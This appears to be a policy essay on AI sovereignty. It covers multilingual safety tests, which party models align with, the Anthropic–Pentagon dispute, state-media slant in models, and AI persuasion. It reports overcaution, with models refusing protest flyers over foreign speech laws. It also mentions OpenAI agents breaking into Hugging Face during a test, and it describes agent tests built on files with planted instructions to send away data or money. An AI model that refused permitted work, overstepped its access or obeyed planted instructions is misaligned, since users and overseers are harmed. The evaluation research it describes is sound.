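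*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of this effect by safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Native speakers then judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

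On average they accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Mandarin and Japanese, like Kiswahili, lagged behind English, so the weakness is not confined to lower-resource languages. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of these prompts. Both models protected privacy better in some other languages than in English.

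The choice of model can matter more than the language. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm. These results are indicative. Both models date from 2024, and the institutes mostly ran each test once, with few reviewers per language.

A government cannot simply translate an English safety test and have another AI model grade the answers. The AI grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. In the most common type of disagreement, the answer began with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the grader accepted it. Translated questions can also fail to test what they were meant to test when another country's law differs. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian reviewers noted that this copyright had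 expired in Canada in 2016.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise that extended this method to agents in nine languages. Some tasks were openly fraudulent. Others were harmless, but the files the agent had to read contained planted instructions to send away private data or money. An agent also failed these harmless tasks if it refused them outright, so it could not pass them by refusing everything. The tools were simulated, which prevented real damage but made the test less realistic.

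Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks and the tools for them, and translated and reviewed material in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that Kenya had run the models itself in any of the institutes' three joint exercises. The paper also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed a test but did not control the computers, funding and model access behind it were at most partly independent.

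An importing state may be the only one with a strong reason to test a model in its own languages and to retest it after each update. If the model's weights are open, an institute in Nairobi, for example, could run it without asking the developer. The institute would still need chips and funding that lasts beyond a single project.

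## Aligned with whom: the developer, the user, the law or the nation

A tester cannot mark a model's help with copying *The Waste Land* as right or wrong without first choosing a country's law. Alignment raises the same problem, because it means the fit between a system's behaviour and a target. Four targets matter to a government:

- the developer's intentions, meaning how the company wanted the system to behave
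- the user's wishes
- the law of the place where people use the system
- the values of the people who live there.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes between the user, the developer and society, and calls an assistant misaligned if it favours one of them too much at the expense of the others. A system aligned with one party or standard can easily conflict with another.

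| Behaviour | Developer's intentions | User's wishes | Local law | Values of most people there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model declines to discuss the Tiananmen killings of 1989 with a student in Kenya | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | Probably conflicts |
| A model writes a post denying the Holocaust for a user in Germany to publish | Probably conflicts | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| A model helps a firm find new widows and sell them poor but legal investments | Depends on the developer | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
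| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Conflicts | Conflicts | Conflicts | Conflicts |

The Hugging Face break-in is misalignment in the sense most AI researchers use, because the agents did something nobody wanted. The Chinese model in Kenya is working as designed, and better training methods would only make it refuse more reliably. The student objects to whose wishes the designers followed.

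In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel divides the problem into a technical part, how to make a model follow chosen values, and a normative part, which values to choose. A government needs progress on both. If a developer cannot get a model to follow the developer's own intentions, it cannot get the model to follow a national law such as Kenya's.

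### When a model brings its home state's rules with it

Chinese regulations restrict what public chatbots may say about politics. If a developer trains a model to follow those limits and exports it to a country such as Kenya, the developer's intentions also restrict what the model tells people there, even though Chinese law does not apply in Kenya and its government never agreed to the limits.

This matters more if the model gives a false account of 1989 than if it openly declines to answer, because the student can look elsewhere after a refusal but may never notice a false account.

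Democracies can export their rules too. American law protects Holocaust denial as free speech, so a model that refused only what is illegal in the United States would also produce it for users in Germany, where publicly denying the Holocaust is a crime.

A state that produces AI models may ask for them to be aligned with its interests as well as its laws. When the US government lifted its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's best models, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Officials said they worried that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards, a concern most importing states would share. But a model aligned with American interests could work against another country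 using it on matters of trade or espionage.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A developer can also disagree with its own government. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Claude's terms of use permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and attacks targets by itself. The fullest account of what followed is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by a federal trial court in San Francisco.

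In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seems to. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

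The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, and Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

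Some commentators accepted the Pentagon's principle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may decline government business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Gruber (2026), a technology writer, asked whether elected leaders or the heads of defence contractors should set defence policy. He also pointed out that Congress, which could have set legal limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, was absent from the dispute.

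On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security and label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Or he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

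Anthropic challenged the two labels in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favor in San Francisco in August, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk, under the law in question | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
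| Whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude | Not once it has delivered a model | Yes, through the restrictions it builds in |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Label unlawful | Label upheld |

The rulings can both stand because the laws differ. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, Bot Mutiny reports. But the judges disagreed about the government's motive. Lin relied partly on the friendly email and on the government's continuing work with Anthropic on a newer model, neither of which suggested real fear of sabotage. The appeals court majority relied on the timeline, in which Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding and the Pentagon had kept working with it until the negotiations failed, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply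 Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

They also disagreed about how much control a developer keeps. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model it has delivered to the Pentagon, and that the two prohibitions existed only in the contract. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Both points are correct, because a delivered copy stays the same but the developer's choices shape the next version.

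The majority's reasoning could apply to any developer, since all developers shape their models through training. The government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law more narrowly. Bot Mutiny reports that she argued the word "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because the law's definition lists acts such as sabotage. On her reading, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

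On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has, since 2018, reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

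An importing state that disliked a developer's limits could also switch suppliers, but it could not threaten to compel an American company to drop them. It could not rely on such limits to protect its own people either, because the surveillance clause covered only Americans and the same terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence work.

### Legal requests that most people would find wrong

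Suppose a firm asks an AI agent to search public death notices for new widows and write each of them a personal letter selling a poor investment. In a country where this is legal, writing the letters would satisfy both the user and the law, but most citizens would probably want the agent to refuse.

One reason to side with the citizens is that lawmakers wrote many rules when such schemes needed staff. Researching and writing to ten thousand widows was expensive, and some employees would have refused to do it. AI removes both obstacles while the law stays the same. Anthropic makes the same kind of argument about surveillance.

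But a rule that lets majority disapproval override the law would also do harm. In a country where homosexuality is legal but unpopular, a model that followed majority opinion might refuse to help two men plan a wedding party. People can read a law, challenge it in court and vote to change it, but there is no official text of "what most people would find wrong".

Some legal scholars therefore want AI developers to align their systems with the law itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when their users order them to. They are especially concerned about governments, because an official who wants to do something illegal usually needs the help of subordinates, who may refuse, while an agent loyal only to its user would comply.

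A law-following agent would make some judgement of its own about whether an order was legal. Under the "all lawful uses" clause that the Pentagon wanted, by contrast, the model does what the Pentagon asks, and the Pentagon promises to stay within the law.

Such judgements are often difficult because laws are vague and conflict across borders, and an agent in the middle of a task cannot wait for a court. An agent asked in July 2026 whether Hegseth's labels were lawful could not have given a reliable answer, since federal judges later disagreed on the question. Law-following works better for clear violations, such as breaking into a computer, than for disputed ones. A law-following model would also help to enforce bad laws, such as a ban on criticising the government.

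### The argument that AI should follow national values

If law leaves gaps, a government may want AI systems to follow the nation's values as well. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Nations have distinct values.
2. Somebody can find out what those values are.
3. The state may speak for them.
4. AI systems used in a country should follow them.

Countries differ on average over matters such as religion and authority, but people within a country also differ from one another. In the Anthropic dispute, Hegseth called the company's position incompatible with "American principles", while Amodei said that some uses of AI undermine "democratic values". Retired military officers and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?*, compared survey answers from dozens of countries and found more agreement than disagreement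 about which values matter most. A defender of the first premise can reply that nations need to differ only on some questions, such as how to speak about a monarch or a prophet, and that the premise is plausible for those questions.

Public consultation can show what people value, within limits. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Participants agreed on most of the rules, but the researchers left out proposals that divided the main groups of voters, so the method worked best where people already agreed.

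*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) suggests ways for a model to represent disagreement instead of removing it. The model can present the range of reasonable views, adopt a particular view when asked, or give answers in the same proportions as the population. If 70% of a country opposes a policy, a model using the third method would oppose it in about seven answers out of ten. These methods suit questions of opinion better than actions, because an agent must either send a letter or not send it.

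The third premise is weakest where governments suppress opinion. If citizens risk prison for an honest answer, neither a survey nor an election can show whether the state describes their values correctly. An elected government has a much better claim to represent its citizens' values, but democratic procedure does not settle which part of the government speaks for the nation. Hegseth, for example, set the "any lawful use" policy in a memo he issued himself. A law debated and passed by Congress would have been better evidence of what Americans want, and courts could have reviewed it.

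Even if a state knows its people's values and represents them fairly, that does not mean every AI system should follow those values. The wedding party example shows what minorities could lose. Gabriel argues that because people disagree deeply about morality, developers should look for principles that everyone could accept as fair, and considers human rights as one possible basis.

Human rights could set a minimum standard that protects everyone, and AI systems would follow national values only where those values meet it. States disagree about what some rights require, especially free speech. But every member of the United Nations has ratified at least one of the main human rights treaties, so a government that rejects the standard entirely is usually rejecting a treaty it has signed.

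Another reply is to let users choose. A religious family and a secular one can set the same chatbot differently, without the state deciding which of them is typical of the nation. This works well for private conversations between adults, but badly when a system acts on someone other than its user. If a benefits office uses AI to assess claims, the official is the user, and the claimant has no setting to change. The case for a national standard is therefore much stronger for public services than for private chatbots, and the standard is easier to defend when a legislature has written it down.

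## Whether models carry national values and pass them to users

A country can set its own standard for public services, but its citizens will still use foreign chatbots for homework, letters and news. Some officials would restrict foreign models for that reason. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that such officials in the United States have a larger fear about Chinese models, which is that mass use could gradually bring society closer to Beijing's worldview.

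This cultural argument depends on three factual claims: models from different countries answer differently, the difference comes from how developers make them, and the answers change the people who read them. Researchers have plenty of evidence that models have a value slant, a measurable lean toward one country's or group's views, but they know much less about how the slant affects users.

### How much models differ by country

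Chinese and American models differ most plainly in what they refuse to discuss. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, Wikipedia pages blocked in China, and Human Rights Watch reports. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0 to 2.8% of the time.

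Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. But the rate for two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, was about 8%, within the American range.

Most of those models date from 2023, and Chinese models have changed since. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked more than twenty current models hundreds of politically sensitive questions for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed the official position instead. A test that counts only refusals would now miss much of these models' slant.

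The national groups also overlap. When Ozerov asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the main documented abuses. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 leaned further toward China than several Chinese models, and the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro leaned less toward it than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These scores depend on the definition of a pro-China answer, which was one that agreed with official positions, sided with government authority, or described the Chinese government positively by the standards of a Western liberal democracy.

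CAISI uses a narrower measure, how often a model's answers agree with Chinese Communist Party narratives. In its September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American models. For DeepSeek V3.1 the rate was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic. Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions in between, so Kimi's 26% and DeepSeek's 12% are not directly comparable.

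All of these tests asked about subjects that are sensitive in China, the subjects on which Chinese models are most likely to stand out. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. In late 2024 they asked 19 models from four regions to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. They then asked each model, in a new conversation, to rate how favourable each of its own descriptions was on a five-point scale. This method avoids asking a model for its opinions directly, which tends to produce answers that change with the wording of the question.

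American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because both the language and the country of origin differ in this comparison, it overstates the effect of origin alone.

Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than other American models to figures associated with equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was comparatively favourable to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's model to China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was targeting the domestic market and Alibaba an international one. A buyer can therefore infer rather little about a model's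 politics from the fact that it is Chinese.

### Comparisons with surveys of people's values

Most people use "national values" to mean views on religion, family or authority, rather than views of individuals such as Liu Xiaobo. Researchers measure these values in models by asking them the questions that pollsters ask the public. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models' answers with survey answers from 107 countries and territories. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as a person from a particular country improved the match for 71 to 81% of countries.

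Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. The Anthropic model they tested gave answers closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating a question into another language did not reliably bring the model's answers closer to the opinions of that language's speakers.

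These results support the complaint that American models treat Western attitudes as the default. But neither group tested a model from another country, so the results don't show that American ownership is the cause. If developers in Seoul and Hangzhou train on much of the same English web text, their models may also favor Western attitudes. The surveys also allow only fixed answers, and Ozerov found that forcing models to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially.

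### Answers about other countries

A state that imports a model may care more about the model's answers on that state than about its answers on Tiananmen. CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 places, including Kenya, Estonia and Brazil, for its study *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). The topics ranged from cuisine to political opposition.

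The answers on food, geography and most economic subjects were normal. On sensitive subjects, two of the models often switched from discussing the country in question to Chinese diplomatic language. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 soon turned to China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party. Kimi switched to such language in 69% of its English answers about political opposition, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 19%. Whether the country was friendly to China made no difference.

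On the ten most affected topics, China's framing substantially took over 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin. An AI model did the scoring, and CEIAS asked each question only once. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. So the figures describe what an OpenRouter customer would have seen in April 2026, and a ministry running the same model on its own computers might get different answers.

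### What causes the slant

At least four things can tilt a model's answers, and they matter differently to a government that plans to download the model.

| Cause | Sign that it is at work | Does it remain in a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|
| General training text | The model favours a government that never regulated its developer | Yes |
| Post-training | The model refuses a request about one country and accepts the same request about another | Yes, unless further training removes it |
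| Filters around the service | The service blocks an answer that the model alone would give | No |
| Language of the question | The answer changes when only the language does | Yes, for users of that language |

Chinese developers have a strong legal reason to build in a slant during post-training. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". According to CEIAS, a developer seeking approval must submit a test of 2,000 questions, and the model must either refuse or stay within official limits on at least 90% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions.

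The version of ChatGLM that refused only 10% of Pan and Xu's questions came out before the rules took effect, which is consistent with regulation causing refusals. But the model's academic origins might explain its low refusal rate equally well. Stronger evidence comes from 30 less sensitive questions, on which the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. If Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious in general, the gap should have been similar on those questions. Pan and Xu still say they have not proved that regulation is the cause.

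Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on ten models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They kept each political request the same and changed only whether it was set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They were also more sensitive to requests that could help people organise than to requests that criticised the government, even when the aim was a peaceful rally supporting it.

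This pattern would be an odd result of ordinary caution. It matches what political scientists know about Chinese censors, who often tolerate complaints but remove posts that might bring a crowd together. It is unclear how the pattern got into the models, because Liu and colleagues could not separate the effect of regulation from those of training data and the developers' own choices.

Filters are easier to identify. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes DeepSeek's own service returning the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. A government that runs the model itself avoids such filters, but the rest of the slant remains. CAISI tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models and still found the Chinese Communist Party's narratives in their answers. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026)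 cites research that traced the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 to the model's weights.

Censorship can also make a model look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 models would help with political influence operations, and Chinese models complied with fewer of the harmful requests than most Western ones. To detect censorship, the test included claims critical of China that appear in mainstream reporting. Ten of the 19 models handled these much like any other political topic, but some blocked them, so part of their apparent restraint was a reaction to criticism of China. Two Chinese developers' models scored poorly for integrity partly because of this censorship.

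The language of a question mostly brings out tendencies that a model already has from training. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The difference was much larger in Chinese models. It was slightly smaller in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Models may infer from the language where the user lives and adjust their answers to suit that place. Chinese models generally became less favourable to China when told they were working for a company in the United States.

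Pan and Xu find that a model's origin affects refusals more than language does. Language also doesn't reliably predict how closely an answer will follow China's official position. Qwen 3.5 inserted China's framing at roughly the same rate, 14%, in English and Mandarin. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* reports that when the China Media Project asked an earlier Qwen model whether foreign opinion of China threatens national security, the English answer followed official priorities more closely than the Chinese and Danish ones. A government that tests a model only in English, or only in its own language, could miss the problem.

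### How state media reaches models made elsewhere

No Chinese regulator approves American models, so the reason they lean toward Beijing when answering in Chinese is less obvious. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents six linked studies that trace this lean to general training text.

Researchers searched the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages that matched state-scripted news or articles from the Communist Party's study app. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. The share was 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

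Developers of closed models don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorized text from state media. The researchers gave the models the first half of distinctive state media phrases. The models completed 3 to 10% of them correctly, at least as often as they completed ordinary phrases from the web, so their training data probably included state media material.

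The presence of propaganda in a model's training data does not prove that it affects the model's answers, so the third study tested this with an experiment. Waight and colleagues took Meta's Llama 2, which had hardly any Chinese state media in its original training data, and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news articles. They then compared the two models' answers to questions about Chinese politics asked in Chinese. The retrained model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the training had no effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while a model retrained on 64,000 articles described China as democratic, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*.

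Scripted news had a stronger effect than other state media, which in turn had a stronger effect than ordinary Chinese web text, so the model was responding to the content and not just to more Chinese. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. But 6,400 articles at the end of training probably influence a small model more than they would if a developer mixed them into trillions of tokens. The experiment shows that state media can influence a model, but it doesn't measure how much state media has influenced any particular commercial model.

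The fourth and fifth studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking identical questions in Chinese and English. Nine people who did not know which language an answer came from judged GPT-3.5's Chinese-language answer more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of comparisons. There was no meaningful difference on questions unrelated to China. With AI models as judges, the figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, Osmonbekov reports. The pattern also appeared with questions real users had asked.

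Waight and colleagues compared answers in English with answers in the main local language for 37 countries. The local-language answers were more favourable to the government where the press was less free, and differed little from the English ones where it was very free. This result is only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. The commercial models in the paper are now old, but the team has since repeated the audits on current ones, and every one still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English.

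A ban on Chinese models would therefore not stop citizens who read Chinese from encountering Chinese state media content through Claude or GPT. Neither developer intended this, and it did not require a request from the Chinese government.

It also creates a problem for countries that want a model of their own. Suppose a government has closed most independent newspapers while its news agency publishes hundreds of articles a day. If a university there trains a model on text in the national language, most of the text about politics will be official. The model can pick up the government's propaganda even if the engineers want it to be neutral, and it can go on praising that government's leaders after they lose an election.

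American developers may also be building other countries' speech laws into their models, perhaps out of caution. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising political leaders. On average the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer ones.

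Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about China's president, Xi Jinping, but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro refused most requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, and its reasoning usually mentioned the laws against insulting them. The researchers were in Australia, where those laws do not apply. An American chatbot could therefore refuse a request from a Thai exile in Sydney because of Thai law. Developers can avoid this, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests.

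### Whether adaptation removes the slant

Many organisations use Chinese models without knowing it, because other developers build on them. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 39% of the adapted models that developers posted on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. Whether adapted models keep the original's slant therefore matters even to governments that may never buy a Chinese model directly.

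A model trained on another model's answers does not always pick up its censorship, as the American company CTGT found in July 2026 when it trained a new model on answers from a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model had claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the new model said there was. Albergotti notes that CTGT tested only one pair of models and could not explain the result.

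Earlier research found, however, that the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 carried over to models trained on its answers, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). The results may differ because the models were trained on different answers. CTGT built its model for financial work, so its training data may have included few political answers.

Further training of the original model also gives mixed results. Ozerov found that some adapted versions of Qwen lean less toward China, but that the original lean can still appear. According to Lingua Sinica, the China Media Project found that a retrained DeepSeek could still give problematic answers on Beijing's most sensitive subjects. The safest course for a buyer is to test the adapted model itself, since neither the model it was built from nor its developer's assurances can establish how it will answer.

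### Whether models change what users think

A slanted answer affects a country's values only if people believe it and keep believing it. Experiments show that AI can change political opinions. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, summarises earlier research which found that AI-written messages persuade people about as well as human-written ones.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 19 models on 707 political issues, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part. On average, talking with a model moved people's opinions by about nine points on a 100-point scale. Among participants contacted again a month after talking with GPT-4o, roughly 40% of the original effect remained. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that worked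 best also made them less accurate.

Opinions about candidates are harder to change, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about ten points.

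These are large effects for a single conversation, but the researchers had told the models to persuade. A student who asks a Chinese chatbot about the Hong Kong protests gets a short, slanted summary from a model that hasn't been told to persuade anyone. The effect is probably smaller, but it could be harder to resist because the student has no reason to expect advocacy.

Writing assistants come closer to this kind of quiet influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned toward that side.

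The researchers in that experiment gave the assistant its view. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested an ordinary assistant in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, with or without the assistant's suggestions. The assistant tended to suggest American favourites, such as pizza and Christmas, and with its suggestions the Indians' writing became more like the Americans'. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%, but the Americans saved more time because the Indians had to correct more of what they accepted.

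This experiment is the best evidence here that a foreign model can erode a culture without anyone intending it, but it concerns style more than belief. Accepting a suggested sentence about Christmas does not mean an Indian user has stopped celebrating Diwali. The experiment was also small and measured a single session, so it cannot show whether people keep writing that way without the assistant.

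The cultural argument is about the effects of years of ordinary use within a country, which none of these experiments measured. The effects might build up as people ask more questions, or fade as users learn what to distrust. Comparing users of Chinese and American chatbots would not settle the question, because people may choose the chatbot that already suits their views. A school system could find out more by randomly assigning schools to models from different countries and surveying pupils at the start and again two years later, though parents, teachers and other sources of news would also influence the pupils.

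A model's slant can damage government work without persuading anyone. If a foreign ministry asks Kimi K2.5 how Kenya treats its opposition and gets a paragraph on China's principle of non-interference, the briefing is useless even if the official who requested it isn't persuaded. Subtler errors may remain in the final document. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China into routine tasks that weren't mainly about politics. An official who knows the subject can correct such a term, but a ministry that publishes the text unread accidentally adopts China's position on Taiwan.

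## What AI sovereignty means: control, access and independence

A government that worries about slanted answers, unsafe systems or an interrupted supply often concludes that it needs AI sovereignty. Broadly, the phrase means a state's ability to decide how AI is made, run and used in its territory, but politicians use it for three different goals:

- legal control, the power to set and enforce rules for AI used in the country
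- assured access, a reliable supply of foreign systems
- independence, the ability to do without foreign suppliers.

A state can have control, access or independence without the other two. In June 2026, European lawmakers had legal control over Anthropic's Fable 5 because they could have banned it from their market, but they lacked assured access and independence. They had no power to bring it back once the American government had forced its withdrawal.

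The United Arab Emirates has more assured access than most importing states because it made a deal with the United States over computing power. In return, it gave up some control over AI at home, and it still depends on American chips.

The United States comes closest to independence because its companies train the best models, although they use chips made in Taiwan. But its government probably had no clear legal power to stop Americans from using an American model, as the law professor Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode*. It also has no assurance that China will keep releasing the open-weight models that many American start-ups use.

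### Controlling training and controlling where a model runs

Independence can also apply to only one stage of AI. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish training sovereignty from inference sovereignty, which is control over the computers that run a model, regardless of who trained it. A ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers has only inference sovereignty. A university that trains a national model but offers it to the public through an American cloud service has only training sovereignty.

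Inference sovereignty gives more protection against a cut-off. The ministry's copy keeps working if China stops releasing models, while the university's service could go offline in an afternoon. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite analysts who say that running models accounts for most of AI's economic value and nearly all of its legal exposure, although most of the funding governments announce is for training them.

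To secure its access to an AI model, a government needs its own copy of the weights and enough chips to run it. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 chips for its Kimi K3 model. A data centre on national soil is not enough by itself. In June 2026, customers who used Anthropic's models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the American order applied to Anthropic itself.

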